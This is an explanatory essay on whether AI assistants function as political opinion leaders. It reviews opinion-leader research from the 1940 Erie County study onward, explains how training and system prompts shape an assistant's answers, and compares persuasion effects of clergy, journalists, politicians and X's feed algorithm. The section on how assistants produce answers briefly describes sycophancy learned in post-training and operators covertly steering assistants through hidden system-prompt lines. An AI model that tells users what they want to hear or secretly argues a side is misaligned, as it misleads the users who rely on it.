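# AI assistants as opinion leaders in political communication

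## The two-step flow and how an assistant produces a political answer

AI assistants are conversational products built on large language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. Well-known examples include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. People use them to draft letters and write code, and to ask what a ballot measure would do or whether a politician's claim is true. To answer such a question, an assistant selects some facts over others and puts them in order. Communication researchers have long studied opinion leaders, who do something similar with the news for those around them. Others consult or listen to opinion leaders on public questions, and opinion leaders pass on media content with an interpretation.

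Researchers disagree about whether assistants now play a similar role in politics. Some think assistants are becoming opinion leaders themselves, others expect them to pull users toward the positions of experts, and a third group doubts that they change many minds. The evidence comes from two different situations. Some of it concerns ordinary answers, which an assistant writes when nobody has told it to take a side. The rest concerns steered assistants, which have hidden or open instructions to argue for a position. Evidence that steered assistants persuade people does not prove that ordinary answers do.

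### The Erie County panel

The concept of the opinion leader comes from *The People's Choice* (1944), a study of how voters made up their minds in the 1940 US presidential election between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and two colleagues, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet, conducted the study in Erie County, Ohio. The county had about 43,000 people and a mix of farming and industry, and its vote had stayed close to the national pattern in every presidential election that century.

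*Erie County Study, 1940* (Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, 2006), the archive record of the data, describes four groups of about 600 people each. Interviewers spoke to one group, the panel, every month from May to November, and went back to each of the other three only once. Lowery and De Fleur, in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, explain that the three other groups were used to test whether monthly questioning changed how people thought about the election. If it had, the panel would have diverged from people who had not been questioned since May, but it barely did. The researchers could therefore follow the same voters before, during and after a decision, and ask what had reached them in between.

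The campaign changed few people's minds. About half the voters had already chosen by May, and the speeches and editorials gave them reasons to keep their choice. Roughly 14 percent decided during the campaign, and their decisions fitted their income, religion and place of residence. About 8 percent switched sides. In the last twelve days, when publicity was heaviest, only 54 percent had heard even one political talk on the radio.

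Respondents often mentioned friends and relatives in the interviews. When they described their recent exposure to politics, they cited conversations much more often than radio or print. According to Lowery and De Fleur, the team had no hypothesis about personal contact and changed the study midway to gather what information it could.

Elihu Katz, who later worked with Lazarsfeld, traced the reasoning to three findings in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), a review that Schramm (1960) reprinted in *Mass Communications*. First, voters who decided late or changed their minds were more likely than others to mention personal influence. Second, opinion leaders came in almost equal proportions from every class and occupation. Interviewers had identified them by asking respondents whether they had recently tried to convince anyone of their political ideas, and whether anyone had recently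 asked their advice on a political question. Third, these leaders followed radio, newspapers and magazines more closely than everyone else. From these findings the researchers inferred a two-step flow, in which ideas "often flow from radio and print to opinion leaders" and from them to less active people.

They also offered reasons why talk should work where propaganda failed. A friend reaches people who would never sit through a campaign speech. A friend usually doesn't seem to be seeking anyone's vote, can change the argument when the listener objects, and shows approval when the listener comes to agree. Some people who influence others this way do not know they are doing it.

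Katz acknowledged a gap in this inference, however. A random sample separates individuals from the people they talk to, so Lazarsfeld's team could compare leaders with non-leaders but could not show that the non-leaders followed anyone. The data were consistent with leaders influencing only each other while the uninterested took no part. Katz (2022), in *His Master's Voice*, still described the idea as having started from a suspicion that leaders were better informed about political messages than the people they influenced.

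### *Personal Influence* and Katz's three marks

Later researchers tried to identify both the people who gave advice and the people who took it. The sociologist Robert Merton asked 86 residents of a small New Jersey town whom they turned to for advice, and counted anyone named four or more times as a leader. In *Personal Influence* (1955), Katz and Lazarsfeld reported a larger attempt in Decatur, Illinois. Their interviewers asked women about recent decisions on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs, then looked for the people the women said had influenced them. They also started with people who said they had given advice and looked for those who had supposedly taken it.

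In the second check, about two-thirds of the supposed followers confirmed that the conversation had taken place, and about 80 percent of those confirmed that they had received advice. Little more than half therefore confirmed both, and the rate was considerably lower for public affairs than for shopping or fashion. Unless followers are very forgetful, self-report overstates leadership, and the Erie County study relied on self-report alone.

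The Decatur results agreed with those of 1940 on the main point. The women reported that other people influenced their choices of products, clothes and films more often and more effectively than any of the media did. Leadership was also limited to particular subjects, so a woman whose advice others sought on groceries had no special standing on films. Most influence ran between people of similar age and circumstances, but leaders in public affairs were concentrated in the highest status group, and there were slight signs that they influenced people of lower status.

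What, then, sets a leader apart from a follower who is outwardly much the same? Katz's review gives three marks.

- Who one is. A leader embodies something the group values, and followers want to resemble the leader. Young unmarried women led in fashion because the culture prized youth.
- What one knows. Others must think the leader competent. Among doctors, the colleagues most often named as advisers were specialists in internal medicine, the most "scientific" of the practicing physicians.
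- Whom one knows. A leader needs to be within reach of people who care about the subject, and needs contacts outside the group from which to bring something back.

Interest in a subject does not by itself make someone an opinion leader. A middle-aged woman in Decatur might care about clothes as much as a younger one, but she was less likely to be a fashion leader, and Katz suggested this was because fewer of her acquaintances shared the interest. In this account, a group makes a person its leader on a certain subject for a certain time.

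Researchers studying doctors in four Midwestern cities used pharmacy records, rather than the doctors' memories, to date each doctor's first prescription of a new drug. Doctors whom colleagues often named as friends or discussion partners adopted the drug sooner, and these ties mattered more than age, medical school or reading of journals. Contact with colleagues gave doctors both news of the drug and the confidence to take a risk. Katz concluded that personal relations carry information, apply pressure to conform and provide support, and that the two-step hypothesis had dealt almost entirely with information.

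### Multi-step flow, one-step flow and influencers

The two-step model was soon revised. Leaders in Decatur, and in a 1948 voting study in Elmira, New York, often said that other people had influenced their decisions more than the media had, so a long chain of conversations might separate a decision from any newspaper that had influenced it. AURA Lab's summary *two step flow* describes the revised model as a multi-step or networked flow, in which leaders influence one another and audiences also go to the media directly.

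In a more radical revision, *The One-Step Flow of Communication* (Bennett and Manheim, 2006) argued that American public communication had moved toward messages aimed at particular individuals, who no longer needed an opinion leader to explain them. Bennett and Manheim attributed this partly to technology that let campaigns target people precisely, and partly to social change. As Bennett and Iyengar (2008) describe it, the early research was done when many Americans belonged to parties, churches, unions and service organizations, and discussion within these groups filtered messages from outside. That filter weakens when people have looser ties to such groups. Bennett and Manheim say that opinion leaders still exist, but that they now tend to reinforce opinions their listeners already half hold, and less often reframe an issue for them.

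Evidence from social media suggests that two-step flow persists alongside newer patterns. Hilbert, Vásquez and colleagues (2016), in *One-step, two-step, network-step?*, gathered more than 150,000 tweets about nine environmental movements in Chile and found two-step flows, direct one-step flows and more complicated network flows together. However, protest movements on Twitter are a special case, and records of who addressed or repeated whom don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

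In *Revisiting opinion leadership in the digital realm*, Harff, Stehr and Schmuck (2025) conclude that influencers generally meet Katz's criteria for opinion leaders: they stand for certain values, sit at the center of large networks and have taught themselves a subject. But an influencer can have a million followers, far more people than a neighbor could reach. Harff and colleagues therefore sort leaders by two features, the status that comes from the size and origin of their following, and how personally they communicate. Influencers, whom they call "proximal mass opinion leaders", fall between friends and film stars. They built their audiences themselves, by means open to anybody, and they share details of their lives and reply to comments, so even followers who have never exchanged a word with them may feel close to them.

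Katz came to think that researchers should retire the term "opinion leader" because leaders are so hard to identify. Harff and colleagues acknowledge his view but argue for refining the term instead. The definition matters for assistants because no software qualifies if the term covers only members of a person's own circle. Under a broader definition that includes anyone or anything that selects and interprets public information for people who seek it out, whether an assistant qualifies depends on what it does to their opinions.

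### Cues, arguments and frames

"Influence" covers several processes, each affected by different factors. Suppose a state is about to vote on raising its minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour, and an undecided voter asks a friend about it.

The friend might mention that the nurses' union supports the rise and the restaurant owners' association opposes it. A voter who trusts nurses can then decide how to vote without thinking about wages or jobs. That voter is following a cue, which is a signal of where a known person or group stands that people use instead of working through the issue. Clergy, journalists and party leaders supply cues. The friend does too, and knowing how the friend plans to vote may be enough for the voter to decide.

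Alternatively, the friend might say that better-paid workers quit less often and that replacing a worker is expensive, so employers would recover part of what the rise costs them. If the voter weighs this argument and finds it persuasive, it should work nearly as well when the voter doesn't know who made it.

Or the friend might make no recommendation or argument and just talk about a cleaner who works full time and cannot cover the rent. Another friend might talk about a café owner who would have to cut staff hours. Both accounts can be accurate, but they bring different considerations to the voter's mind in the voting booth. The voter has absorbed a frame, and may never notice the influence.

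Researchers can separate the effects of the name attached to a message, the reasons in it, and the selection of true facts by changing one and holding the others constant. Lowery and De Fleur recount an early example by the psychologists Herbert Kelman and Carl Hovland, who played 330 high-school seniors a radio talk in favor of leniency toward juvenile delinquents. The introduction presented the speaker to some students as a juvenile court judge, to others as a member of the studio audience, and to the rest as an audience member with a delinquent past who was out on bail on a drug charge. The judge changed opinions most and the man on bail least. Three weeks later, the judge's advantage had faded among students who got no reminder of the source, but returned among those who heard the introduction again. Students had retained the argument but lost track of who made it. Later studies did not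 always reproduce the results of Hovland's group at Yale, but the design shows how the effects of a source and a message can be separated, and that they may change at different speeds.

The Erie County interviews could not distinguish between kinds of personal influence. A voter who mentioned a brother-in-law might have copied his vote, accepted his reasoning or picked up his way of seeing the election. An assistant's answer raises the same difficulty, because one paragraph on the minimum wage can list who supports it, give reasons and emphasize some aspects of the issue over others. That emphasis can frame the issue even when the answer takes no side.

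### How an assistant arrives at an answer

Now suppose the voter puts the question to an assistant: should the state raise its minimum wage to $15?

Long before that, developers trained the underlying model on a huge number of web pages, books and articles. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Economists' papers, union leaflets, newspaper columns and forum arguments about the minimum wage all influence the model in this way. How much they influence it depends on how often such material appears and on what the developers filtered out or gave extra weight. The trained model has tendencies to continue a text one way more readily than another, rather than a file of opinions to look up.

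A model at this stage might continue the voter's question with three more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on sample conversations, then have people or other models compare alternative answers, and adjust the model toward the preferred ones, often using written guidelines that define a better answer. During post-training, a company decides whether its assistant offers a view on the minimum wage, sets out both sides or declines. Post-training can also introduce unintended habits. If the people who rate answers prefer to hear their own views confirmed, training will reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever view the user seems to hold.

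When the voter opens a conversation, the assistant usually already has a system prompt, a set of instructions from the operator, the company running the product. The user normally does not see it. The operator might use it to set the tone or require balance on political topics. The operator might also add one line instructing the assistant to argue against the rise, which would make it a steered assistant without retraining.

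Many assistants can also search the web. When one does, the model writes a query, a search engine returns results, and software adds passages from those pages to the model's input. On a current ballot measure, these passages can influence the answer more than anything in the training data. The query and the search engine's ranking help determine which newspaper, think tank or campaign site supplies the facts.

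Finally, the answer depends on the voter's own wording. "Would a higher minimum wage help low-paid workers?" and "How many jobs would a $15 minimum wage destroy?" are about the same policy but call for different facts. The answer also depends on earlier messages in the conversation and anything the product has stored about the user.

The model generates its answer from all this one token at a time, usually choosing each token partly at random, so the same question can get somewhat different answers. One reply is therefore weak evidence of an assistant's politics. An assistant's default slant is the average political direction of its ordinary answers, and measuring it takes many questions and repeated runs.

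In terms of the two-step flow, media content reaches an assistant through its training text and web search, while much of the interpretation comes from post-training and the system prompt. These steps overlap, since selecting content is already a kind of interpretation. Several parties also shape the interpretation, whereas a neighbor's view of the news is at least recognizably the neighbor's. A reader can rarely tell which of these parties is responsible for an answer's emphasis.

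### How experiments measure a change of opinion

Lazarsfeld's 8 percent is the share of people who switched for any reason. The panel had no comparable county without a campaign, so nobody could tell how many would have switched anyway. Experiments provide this comparison. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, give one group the conversation or text being tested and the other something else or nothing, and compare opinions afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment.

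In a hypothetical experiment with 2,000 participants, half discuss the minimum wage with an assistant and half discuss gardening, a neutral subject. Afterwards, 550 of the 1,000 people in the wage group support raising the minimum wage, compared with 500 in the gardening group. Three common measures describe this result.

The percentage-point effect is the difference between the two shares, which is 55 minus 50, or 5 points. This is a net figure. The same 5 points could result from 50 people moving toward support and nobody moving away, or from 80 moving toward it and 30 moving away.

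The odds ratio compares the two groups' odds of support, which are the number of people who support the rise divided by the number who do not. The odds are 550/450, or 1.22, in the wage group and 500/500, or 1, in the gardening group, so the odds ratio is 1.22. Support is 55 percent in the wage group and 50 percent in the gardening group, so people in the wage group were 10 percent more likely to support the rise, not 22 percent, as readers often assume from the odds ratio. The effect in percentage points also depends on initial support. If only 10 percent support a policy to begin with, an odds ratio of 1.22 adds about 2 points rather than 5.

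Cohen's d suits answers on a scale. Say participants also rate their support from 0 to 100, with an average of 53 in the wage group and 50 in the gardening group, and that individual ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of 25. Then

d = (53 − 50) / 25 = 0.12.

An effect of 0.2 is small by the usual rule of thumb, so this one is very small. A 5-point shift would still decide many elections if it lasted and reached everyone, but neither is safe to assume. Most participants answer minutes after the conversation, and the Kelman and Hovland students show that opinions can change a lot in three weeks.

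Chance can also affect the measured difference. With 1,000 people in each group, the usual 95 percent margin of error on the 5-point difference is about 4.4 points, so the data are consistent with a true effect anywhere from about 0.6 to 9.4 points. With 100 in each group, the margin is nearly 14 points, and the experiment could not distinguish a 5-point effect from no effect. The choice of comparison matters as much as the size of the groups. An assistant may look persuasive when compared with a chat about gardening, which tests whether the conversation changed opinions at all, but ordinary when compared with a well-written leaflet, which tests whether the assistant added anything beyond the arguments themselves.

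## How far clergy, journalists and party leaders move opinion

Researchers could not tell from the Erie County interviews how far any one leader had moved anyone's opinion. Later researchers measured such effects by playing clerics' messages and presidents' speeches to randomly chosen listeners, arranging for news outlets to publish on random dates, and questioning the same people before and after a papal letter. Most of the effects they found are small. The larger ones tend to come from influence that lasted weeks or months, or from leaders who took an unexpected position.

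### Clergy

Clergy should be good at moving opinion because they speak to the same people week after week, their listeners often regard them as authorities on right and wrong, and people can infer from a sermon what the rest of the congregation is likely to think. Researchers have generally expected a religious message to persuade more than a secular one with similar content, and to persuade members of the faith more than outsiders and devout members more than less devout ones.

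Sarkar and Coppock (2026), in *The Effects of Religious Messages and Endorsements on Political Attitudes*, checked these expectations against 43 experiments from 26 papers. They obtained the original data, analyzed every experiment in the same way and pooled the results. Having the data let them include comparisons that the original researchers did not report, which made up 31 percent of their estimates. They also converted every attitude to a scale from 0 to 100. A one-point effect means that the average answer moved by a hundredth of the scale, not that one person in a hundred changed sides.

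- A religious message, compared with no message or an unrelated one, moved attitudes by 1.1 points on average, with a margin of error of about 1.6 (36 estimates).
- A religious message, compared with a similar secular message, moved them by 0.9 points, with a margin of about 2 (14 estimates).
- A religious leader's endorsement of a policy moved them by 1 point, with a margin of about 2.5 (8 estimates).

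None of these averages is distinguishable from zero, but the individual results range from 14 points in the wrong direction to 31 in the intended one. Small samples account for much but not all of that spread. For messages compared with no message, Sarkar and Coppock estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If those effects follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of such messages would have an effect between −2.5 and +4.7 points.

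Some messages clearly worked. A Hindu message against sectarianism in India had an effect of 11 points. In Nigeria, a religious message about forgiving people who had left the armed group Boko Haram raised support for taking them back by 10 points. Sarkar and Coppock looked for what the successful messages had in common and found that those most like real religious communication did 3.4 points better. They put little faith in this finding because they looked for it after seeing the results, and they say they do not know why some effects are large and others are not.

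Religious belief did not make the expected difference either. Members of the faith in question moved by about 1 point, and so did everyone else. Sarkar and Coppock made 66 comparisons between members and outsiders or between more and less religious members, and 3 were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. One result in their online appendix contradicts the theory, with the effect of endorsements 2.9 points smaller among more religious people than among less religious people (margin of error about 2.5). That finding rests on only 12 subgroup estimates and could easily disappear.

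In one of the endorsement experiments, 1,130 American evangelicals read that the US government recommended masks against Covid-19. Some also read that the evangelical leader Franklin Graham thought masks were "a huge help." Graham's endorsement raised the importance people gave to masks by 3.2 points on a 0–100 scale. The increase was 2 points among regular churchgoers and 5.3 among the rest.

People may follow a religious leader's endorsement because they want to agree with a group they belong to. They may also infer something about the policy from it, for example that a bill a pastor supports must be fairly moderate. People outside the faith can draw the same inference, which could explain why an endorsement would work on them too. The pooled experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

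Someone who read only the original papers would expect larger effects, since 64 percent of their abstracts reported that a religious message or endorsement had worked. Two experiments on immigration reached different results. Wallsten and Nteta (2016), in *For You Were Strangers in the Land of Egypt*, tested religious leaders' arguments for immigration reform in a large national survey in 2012. They found that Methodist, Southern Baptist and Evangelical Lutheran leaders changed their own members' views on undocumented immigrants and a path to citizenship. Knoll and Baker (2021), in *Politics at the Pulpit*, also ran an experiment in a national survey, but they compared each person's answers on immigration before and after the cue and found no effect.

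The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Sarkar and Coppock list six denominational messages from Wallsten and Nteta's experiment, so the positive result covers half of the groups. Splitting a sample six ways leaves few people in each group, and testing six groups makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance. Wallsten and Nteta's participants also read arguments, so even where opinion moved, the arguments may have mattered more than the bishop's or pastor's name.

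All these experiments probably understate how much clergy influence opinion over a lifetime, because each adds only one short message to everything a churchgoer has already heard. If a pastor has preached about immigrants for ten years, that influence is present in both the treatment and control groups, and the experiment measures only the effect of hearing a little more. The results are therefore a suitable comparison for a single answer from an AI assistant, but not for years of daily use.

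### The papal encyclical on climate change

In June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical, or formal letter of teaching to the Catholic Church. He wrote that scientists agree the climate is warming and that Christians have a religious duty to protect the environment.

Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, used a survey that asked the same Americans in March and October of that year whether Congress, the president, companies and citizens should be doing more about global warming, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among 884 people, being a Catholic who attended church weekly was associated with an extra rise of 0.27 points.

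That figure is the extra change associated with being both Catholic and a weekly churchgoer, after allowing for the changes among Catholics in general and weekly churchgoers in general, which were both slightly negative (−0.11 and −0.08). Taken together, these figures mean that weekly Catholics moved about 0.09 points further than non-Catholics who rarely went to church, and about 0.20 points further than other Catholics. On a 0–100 scale, those differences would be roughly 2 and 5 points.

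The estimate may be too low, because people in the comparison group could also hear about the encyclical. Their concern about the climate rose too, so the pope may have influenced people whom the analysis treats as unaffected. The estimate could instead be too high, because the comparison was not randomized. Anything else that raised the concern of devout Catholics between March and October would look like the pope's influence.

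Schonfeld and Winter-Levy also tried to work out how the encyclical had persuaded people. Weekly Catholics became somewhat more likely to call global warming a religious issue. Those who had doubted that it was happening became more certain that it was, but the sample included only 181 doubters of any religion, and the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Among weekly Catholics, support for climate action rose more with certainty that warming was happening than with seeing it as a religious issue. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy conclude that the pope changed policy views by changing factual beliefs. If so, he influenced people on climate policy much as a trusted science reporter might. But the causation could run the other way, since people who came to support climate action for moral reasons might well have become surer of the science afterwards.

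Other surveys from the same year are less encouraging for the pope. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* found that Americans who had heard of the encyclical were more divided over climate change than those who had not, with liberals more concerned and conservatives less concerned. People who follow the news closely tend to be more partisan already, so awareness of the encyclical may not have caused the division. A panel study from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed 1,381 adults before the encyclical was published, found that awareness alone was not enough for people to accept its message, and linked acceptance to how credible they found Francis.

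### Journalists

Editors rarely let outsiders decide what they publish, which makes journalism hard to study by experiment. But for *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, agreed on subjects with them, and had small groups of outlets publish articles on those subjects on randomly chosen dates. This let them compare what Americans posted on Twitter with and without the articles.

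Posts about the broad policy area, such as jobs or the environment, rose by 13,166 over the week. That increase equals 62.7 percent of a normal day's volume, but roughly a tenth of a normal week's. It is still a lot for a few outlets that most Americans have never heard of, and it was similar across different parts of the population.

The articles also shifted the partisan balance of the conversation. However, King and colleagues counted posts rather than surveying individuals, so the shift could have come from people changing their minds, from people voicing opinions they already held, or both. The experiment is strong evidence that journalists influence what people talk about, but weaker evidence that they influence what people believe.

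Several British newspapers made an unusual switch before the 1997 general election, endorsing Labour after not backing it in 1992. The most famous was the *Sun*, which had supported the Conservatives. The political scientists Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz used a survey that had followed the same voters across both elections to compare readers of the papers that switched with similar people who did not read them. In 2009, they estimated that the papers had persuaded between 10 and 25 percent of their readers to vote Labour, depending on the statistical method.

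This is by far the largest effect on opinion or votes in the literature reviewed here. Exposure may explain part of it, since regular readers saw the paper's new sympathies every day until the vote, in its headlines and photographs as well as in its endorsement. The change of side may also have mattered. *Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023) cites an American study in which newspaper endorsements had the most influence when they came from an unexpected source. However, Ladd and Lenz could not assign newspapers at random, and the *Sun*'s owners may have noticed their readers drifting toward Labour before the drift showed up in the survey.

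In 1987 Benjamin Page, Robert Shapiro and Glenn Dempsey collected 80 pairs of American polls that had asked the same policy question twice, and coded network news from around the same time by who was speaking. A single television commentary in favor of a policy was associated with a rise of more than 4 percentage points in public support. Experts were also persuasive, popular presidents had a small positive effect, and interest groups tended to push opinion away from their positions.

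Page and his colleagues acknowledged that commentators might have been reflecting a consensus already forming among politicians and experts, or in the country generally. If so, the commentary was a sign that opinion was about to move. The study therefore does not show that one commentator could shift the country by 4 points in an evening. It also dates from a period when three networks shared most of the television news audience.

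### Party leaders

Voters often agree with their party's leaders, but that alone is weak evidence of influence, because the voters may have adopted a leader's position or the leader may have chosen a position they already held. Experiments need leaders whose positions can vary, and Donald Trump was a convenient subject because he had publicly taken both sides of several issues.

In an experiment published in 2019, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope asked people about policies, such as the minimum wage, on which Trump had supported both liberal and conservative positions. They told some people that he had supported the liberal position and others that he had supported the conservative one. Republicans moved toward whichever position they heard attributed to him. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics moved most. So did people who called themselves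 conservatives, even when they were told that he had supported the liberal position.

Two years earlier, David Broockman and Daniel Butler had studied the question in the field rather than within a survey. In their experiments, American state legislators sent constituents letters explaining where they stood on an issue. Some letters argued the case at length, and others gave hardly any reasons. Constituents often came to agree with their legislator, and the short letters worked about as well as the long ones. Both experiments suggest that the leader's name accounted for most of the change in opinion.

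Afrouzi and colleagues reached a different conclusion by separating the speaker's effect from the speech's. They used a 2014 address by Barack Obama and a 2019 address by Trump, which both proposed protections for immigrants and tougher enforcement. They cut one passage favorable to immigrants and one unfavorable from each address, and hired an actor to record the same four passages. In October and November 2020, 13,099 Democrats and Republicans heard a president, the actor, a president's Thanksgiving speech pardoning a turkey, or nothing. Everyone then answered 16 questions about immigration, and the researchers averaged the answers into an index.

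Hearing a president talk about immigration moved the index by about 2 to 8 percent in the direction of the speech. The change was significant for seven of the eight combinations of speech and party, all except Democrats listening to Trump's pro-immigrant passage. Hearing only the actor moved the index by 2 to 5 percent, again with seven significant results out of eight. So in most cases people responded to the words, even though the passages were political rhetoric with little evidence in them. The turkey speeches had no detectable effect, so merely hearing Obama's or Trump's voice did not appear to change views on immigration.

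The president's identity added something in only two cases, when a leader broke with his party's line in front of his own supporters:

- Trump's pro-immigrant passage moved Republicans by 6.9 percent, and his identity accounted for 60 percent of that change.
- Obama's anti-immigrant passage moved Democrats by 7.6 percent, and his identity accounted for 44 percent of that change.

Afrouzi and colleagues explain this with a model of a listener who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Let m be the message, s its source and ω the conclusion that immigration is a good thing. Learning who is speaking strengthens the listener's belief in ω when

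(1 − P(s | m)) × (P(ω | s, m) − P(ω | not s, m)) > 0.

The first bracket measures surprise. If a Republican hears the actor read the pro-immigrant passage and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it came from Trump, the surprise is 0.9. The second bracket measures how much more convincing the message is from this source than from another. The formula multiplies the two, so a leader's name has little effect when listeners have already guessed it, and no effect when they think the leader is no more reliable than anyone else.

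The actor's recordings were not truly anonymous, because the introduction told listeners that they were hearing part of a presidential speech. A Democrat who heard a warm passage about immigrants probably assumed it was Obama's. Naming Obama could then add nothing, and some of the effect that the analysis credits to the words may have come from the listener's belief that they were his. The experiment's finding that leaders matter only when they surprise people therefore partly reflects the fact that listeners can't guess the speaker when the message is surprising.

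It also helps reconcile the three experiments. Barber and Pope gave participants a name and a position but no argument, so participants had only the name to go on. Broockman and Butler's constituents would rarely have known beforehand where their state legislator stood. Afrouzi's participants heard a whole passage on one of the most familiar disputes in American politics, and most could guess which side each president was on.

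A smaller experiment in Italy fits the same pattern. In Eurac Research's *Same words, different voice*, 521 people read brief and generally positive statements about migration. Some also learned that the statements came from Roberto Vannacci and Vittorio Feltri, two right-wing figures known for opposing immigration. Right-leaning participants agreed slightly more when they knew the source. Afrouzi and colleagues mention a similar effect on behavior, in which a video of Trump on Fox News encouraging people to get the Covid vaccine increased vaccination.

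### X's feed algorithm

Software also influences which political content people see. In 2023, users of the social media platform X could choose a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first, or an algorithmic feed. The algorithm reordered posts, hid some and added others from accounts the user did not follow. It selected political content but wrote none, so it did only part of what an opinion leader does.

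In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They had no help from X. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed before the study, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off.

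Switching it on moved users to the right. An index of their views on policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95 percent range of 0.04 to 0.21. On individual questions, compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, they were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans emphasize, such as inflation, immigration and crime;
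- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

They did not become more attached to a party or more hostile to the other. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved.

Switching the algorithm *off* had no measurable effect. The same index moved by 0.02 standard deviations, and a small sample doesn't explain the result, because this half of the experiment had three times as many participants as the other. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election also switched the algorithm off and found no political effect. Some readers took that as evidence that feed algorithms don't influence politics.

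Gauthier and colleagues have a better explanation. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organizations, and it favored conservative content over liberal content. People who switched to it began following conservative activists. Those who switched away from it kept following the accounts they had already found, so the activists stayed in their feeds and turning off the algorithm did not undo its influence.

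The asymmetry may also arise because users had chosen their original feed themselves, and someone who turns an algorithm off may react to it differently from someone who accepts the default. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not change the result, but it could not account for traits that the survey did not measure.

An experiment that takes an AI assistant away from regular users could find no change in their opinions even if the assistant influenced them when they first started using it.

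### The effects side by side

| Influence and source | Design | Outcome | Effect | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious messages, Sarkar and Coppock | 36 pooled experimental estimates | Political attitudes, 0–100 scale | +1.1 points (margin 1.6) | Varies; no pooled figure for how long effects last |
| Religious endorsements, Sarkar and Coppock | 8 pooled experimental estimates | Political attitudes, 0–100 scale | +1 point (margin 2.5) | As above |
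| Denominational leaders, Wallsten and Nteta | Survey experiment | Views on immigration | Change in three denominations | During the survey |
| Religious cues, Knoll and Baker | Survey experiment with questions beforehand | Views on immigration | None found | During the survey |
| Pope Francis, Schonfeld and Winter-Levy | Panel of 884, not randomized | Support for climate action, 1–5 scale | +0.27 extra for weekly Catholics; about +0.09 to +0.20 in total, depending on the comparison | About four months after publication |
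| Small news outlets, King and colleagues | Randomized publication dates | Twitter posts on a policy area | +62.7% of one day's volume | Over one week |
| British newspapers, Ladd and Lenz | Panel with matched readers, not randomized | Vote for Labour | 10–25% of readers | At the 1997 election |
| Television commentators, Page, Shapiro and Dempsey | 80 pairs of polls, not randomized | Public support for a policy | More than 4 percentage points per commentary | At the second poll |
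| Trump's stated position, Barber and Pope | Survey experiment | Support for policies | Republicans moved toward his position, liberal or conservative | During the survey |
| State legislators' letters, Broockman and Butler | Field experiments | Agreement with the legislator | Constituents moved toward the legislator, with or without detailed reasons | In a later survey |
| Presidents' speeches, Afrouzi and colleagues | Experiment with 13,099 people | Index of immigration views | 2–8% in total; the name added about 3–4% in two cases and nothing detectable in the rest | Immediately |
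| X's algorithm, Gauthier and colleagues | Field experiment with 4,965 users | Index of political views | 0.12 standard deviations when switched on; none found when switched off | After about seven weeks |

Ranking these effects by the size of the number would be wrong because the studies measure different things. King's figure counts posts and can't be converted into changes of opinion. The 2 to 8 percent in the speech experiment is a relative change. If Republicans average 60 on a 0–100 index of opposition to immigration, a 6.9 percent fall is about 4 points and takes them to about 56. Converting Gauthier's standard deviations into scale points would require knowing how widely users' opinions varied. The British estimate concerns votes, which are harder to shift than answers on a scale, but the voters were people who had chosen to read a particular newspaper every day.

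The comparison groups also differ. Most of the religious messages were compared with no message or with something irrelevant, which tests the message and the messenger together. Graham's endorsement of masks was compared with the same health advice from the government, and Trump's voice with an actor reading the same words, so those experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the speaker's identity. Even where Trump's identity helped most, it accounted for only about 4 percent of the index, which is at most about 4 points because the index cannot exceed 100.

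The closest human comparison to one ordinary answer from an assistant is one short message from a cleric or politician, with opinions measured soon afterwards. Such messages typically shift opinions by zero to a few points on a 0–100 scale. An assistant that shifted its users' opinions by 2 points in a single conversation would have about as much effect as most of the human leaders in these experiments. The studies of *Sun* readers and X users are a better guide to how months of regular use might affect opinion, but only the X study assigned people at random, and it lasted seven weeks.

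## The case that assistants are becoming opinion leaders

An assistant can matter in politics without being more persuasive than a bishop or a president. People bring political questions to assistants, as they do to human opinion leaders, and the answers select and interpret what the media have reported. One message from a human leader typically moves opinion by between zero and a few points, and each leader reaches only some of the public. One company's assistant answers millions of people. If its answers lean the same way for all of them, a small effect on each user could add up to more than the combined effect of thousands of local leaders.

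### Assistants and Katz's three marks

Katz identified opinion leaders by who they are, what they know and whom they know. Assistants best meet the second criterion, knowledge. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from the month before the US midterm elections, which found that 8 percent of American adults were using chatbots for information about those elections. According to a local news report on the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76 percent of these users wanted candidates' positions on issues, and 71 percent wanted to check something they had heard or read elsewhere. Someone who asks an assistant whether a claim they heard on television is true is treating it much as an Erie County voter might have treated a better-informed friend.

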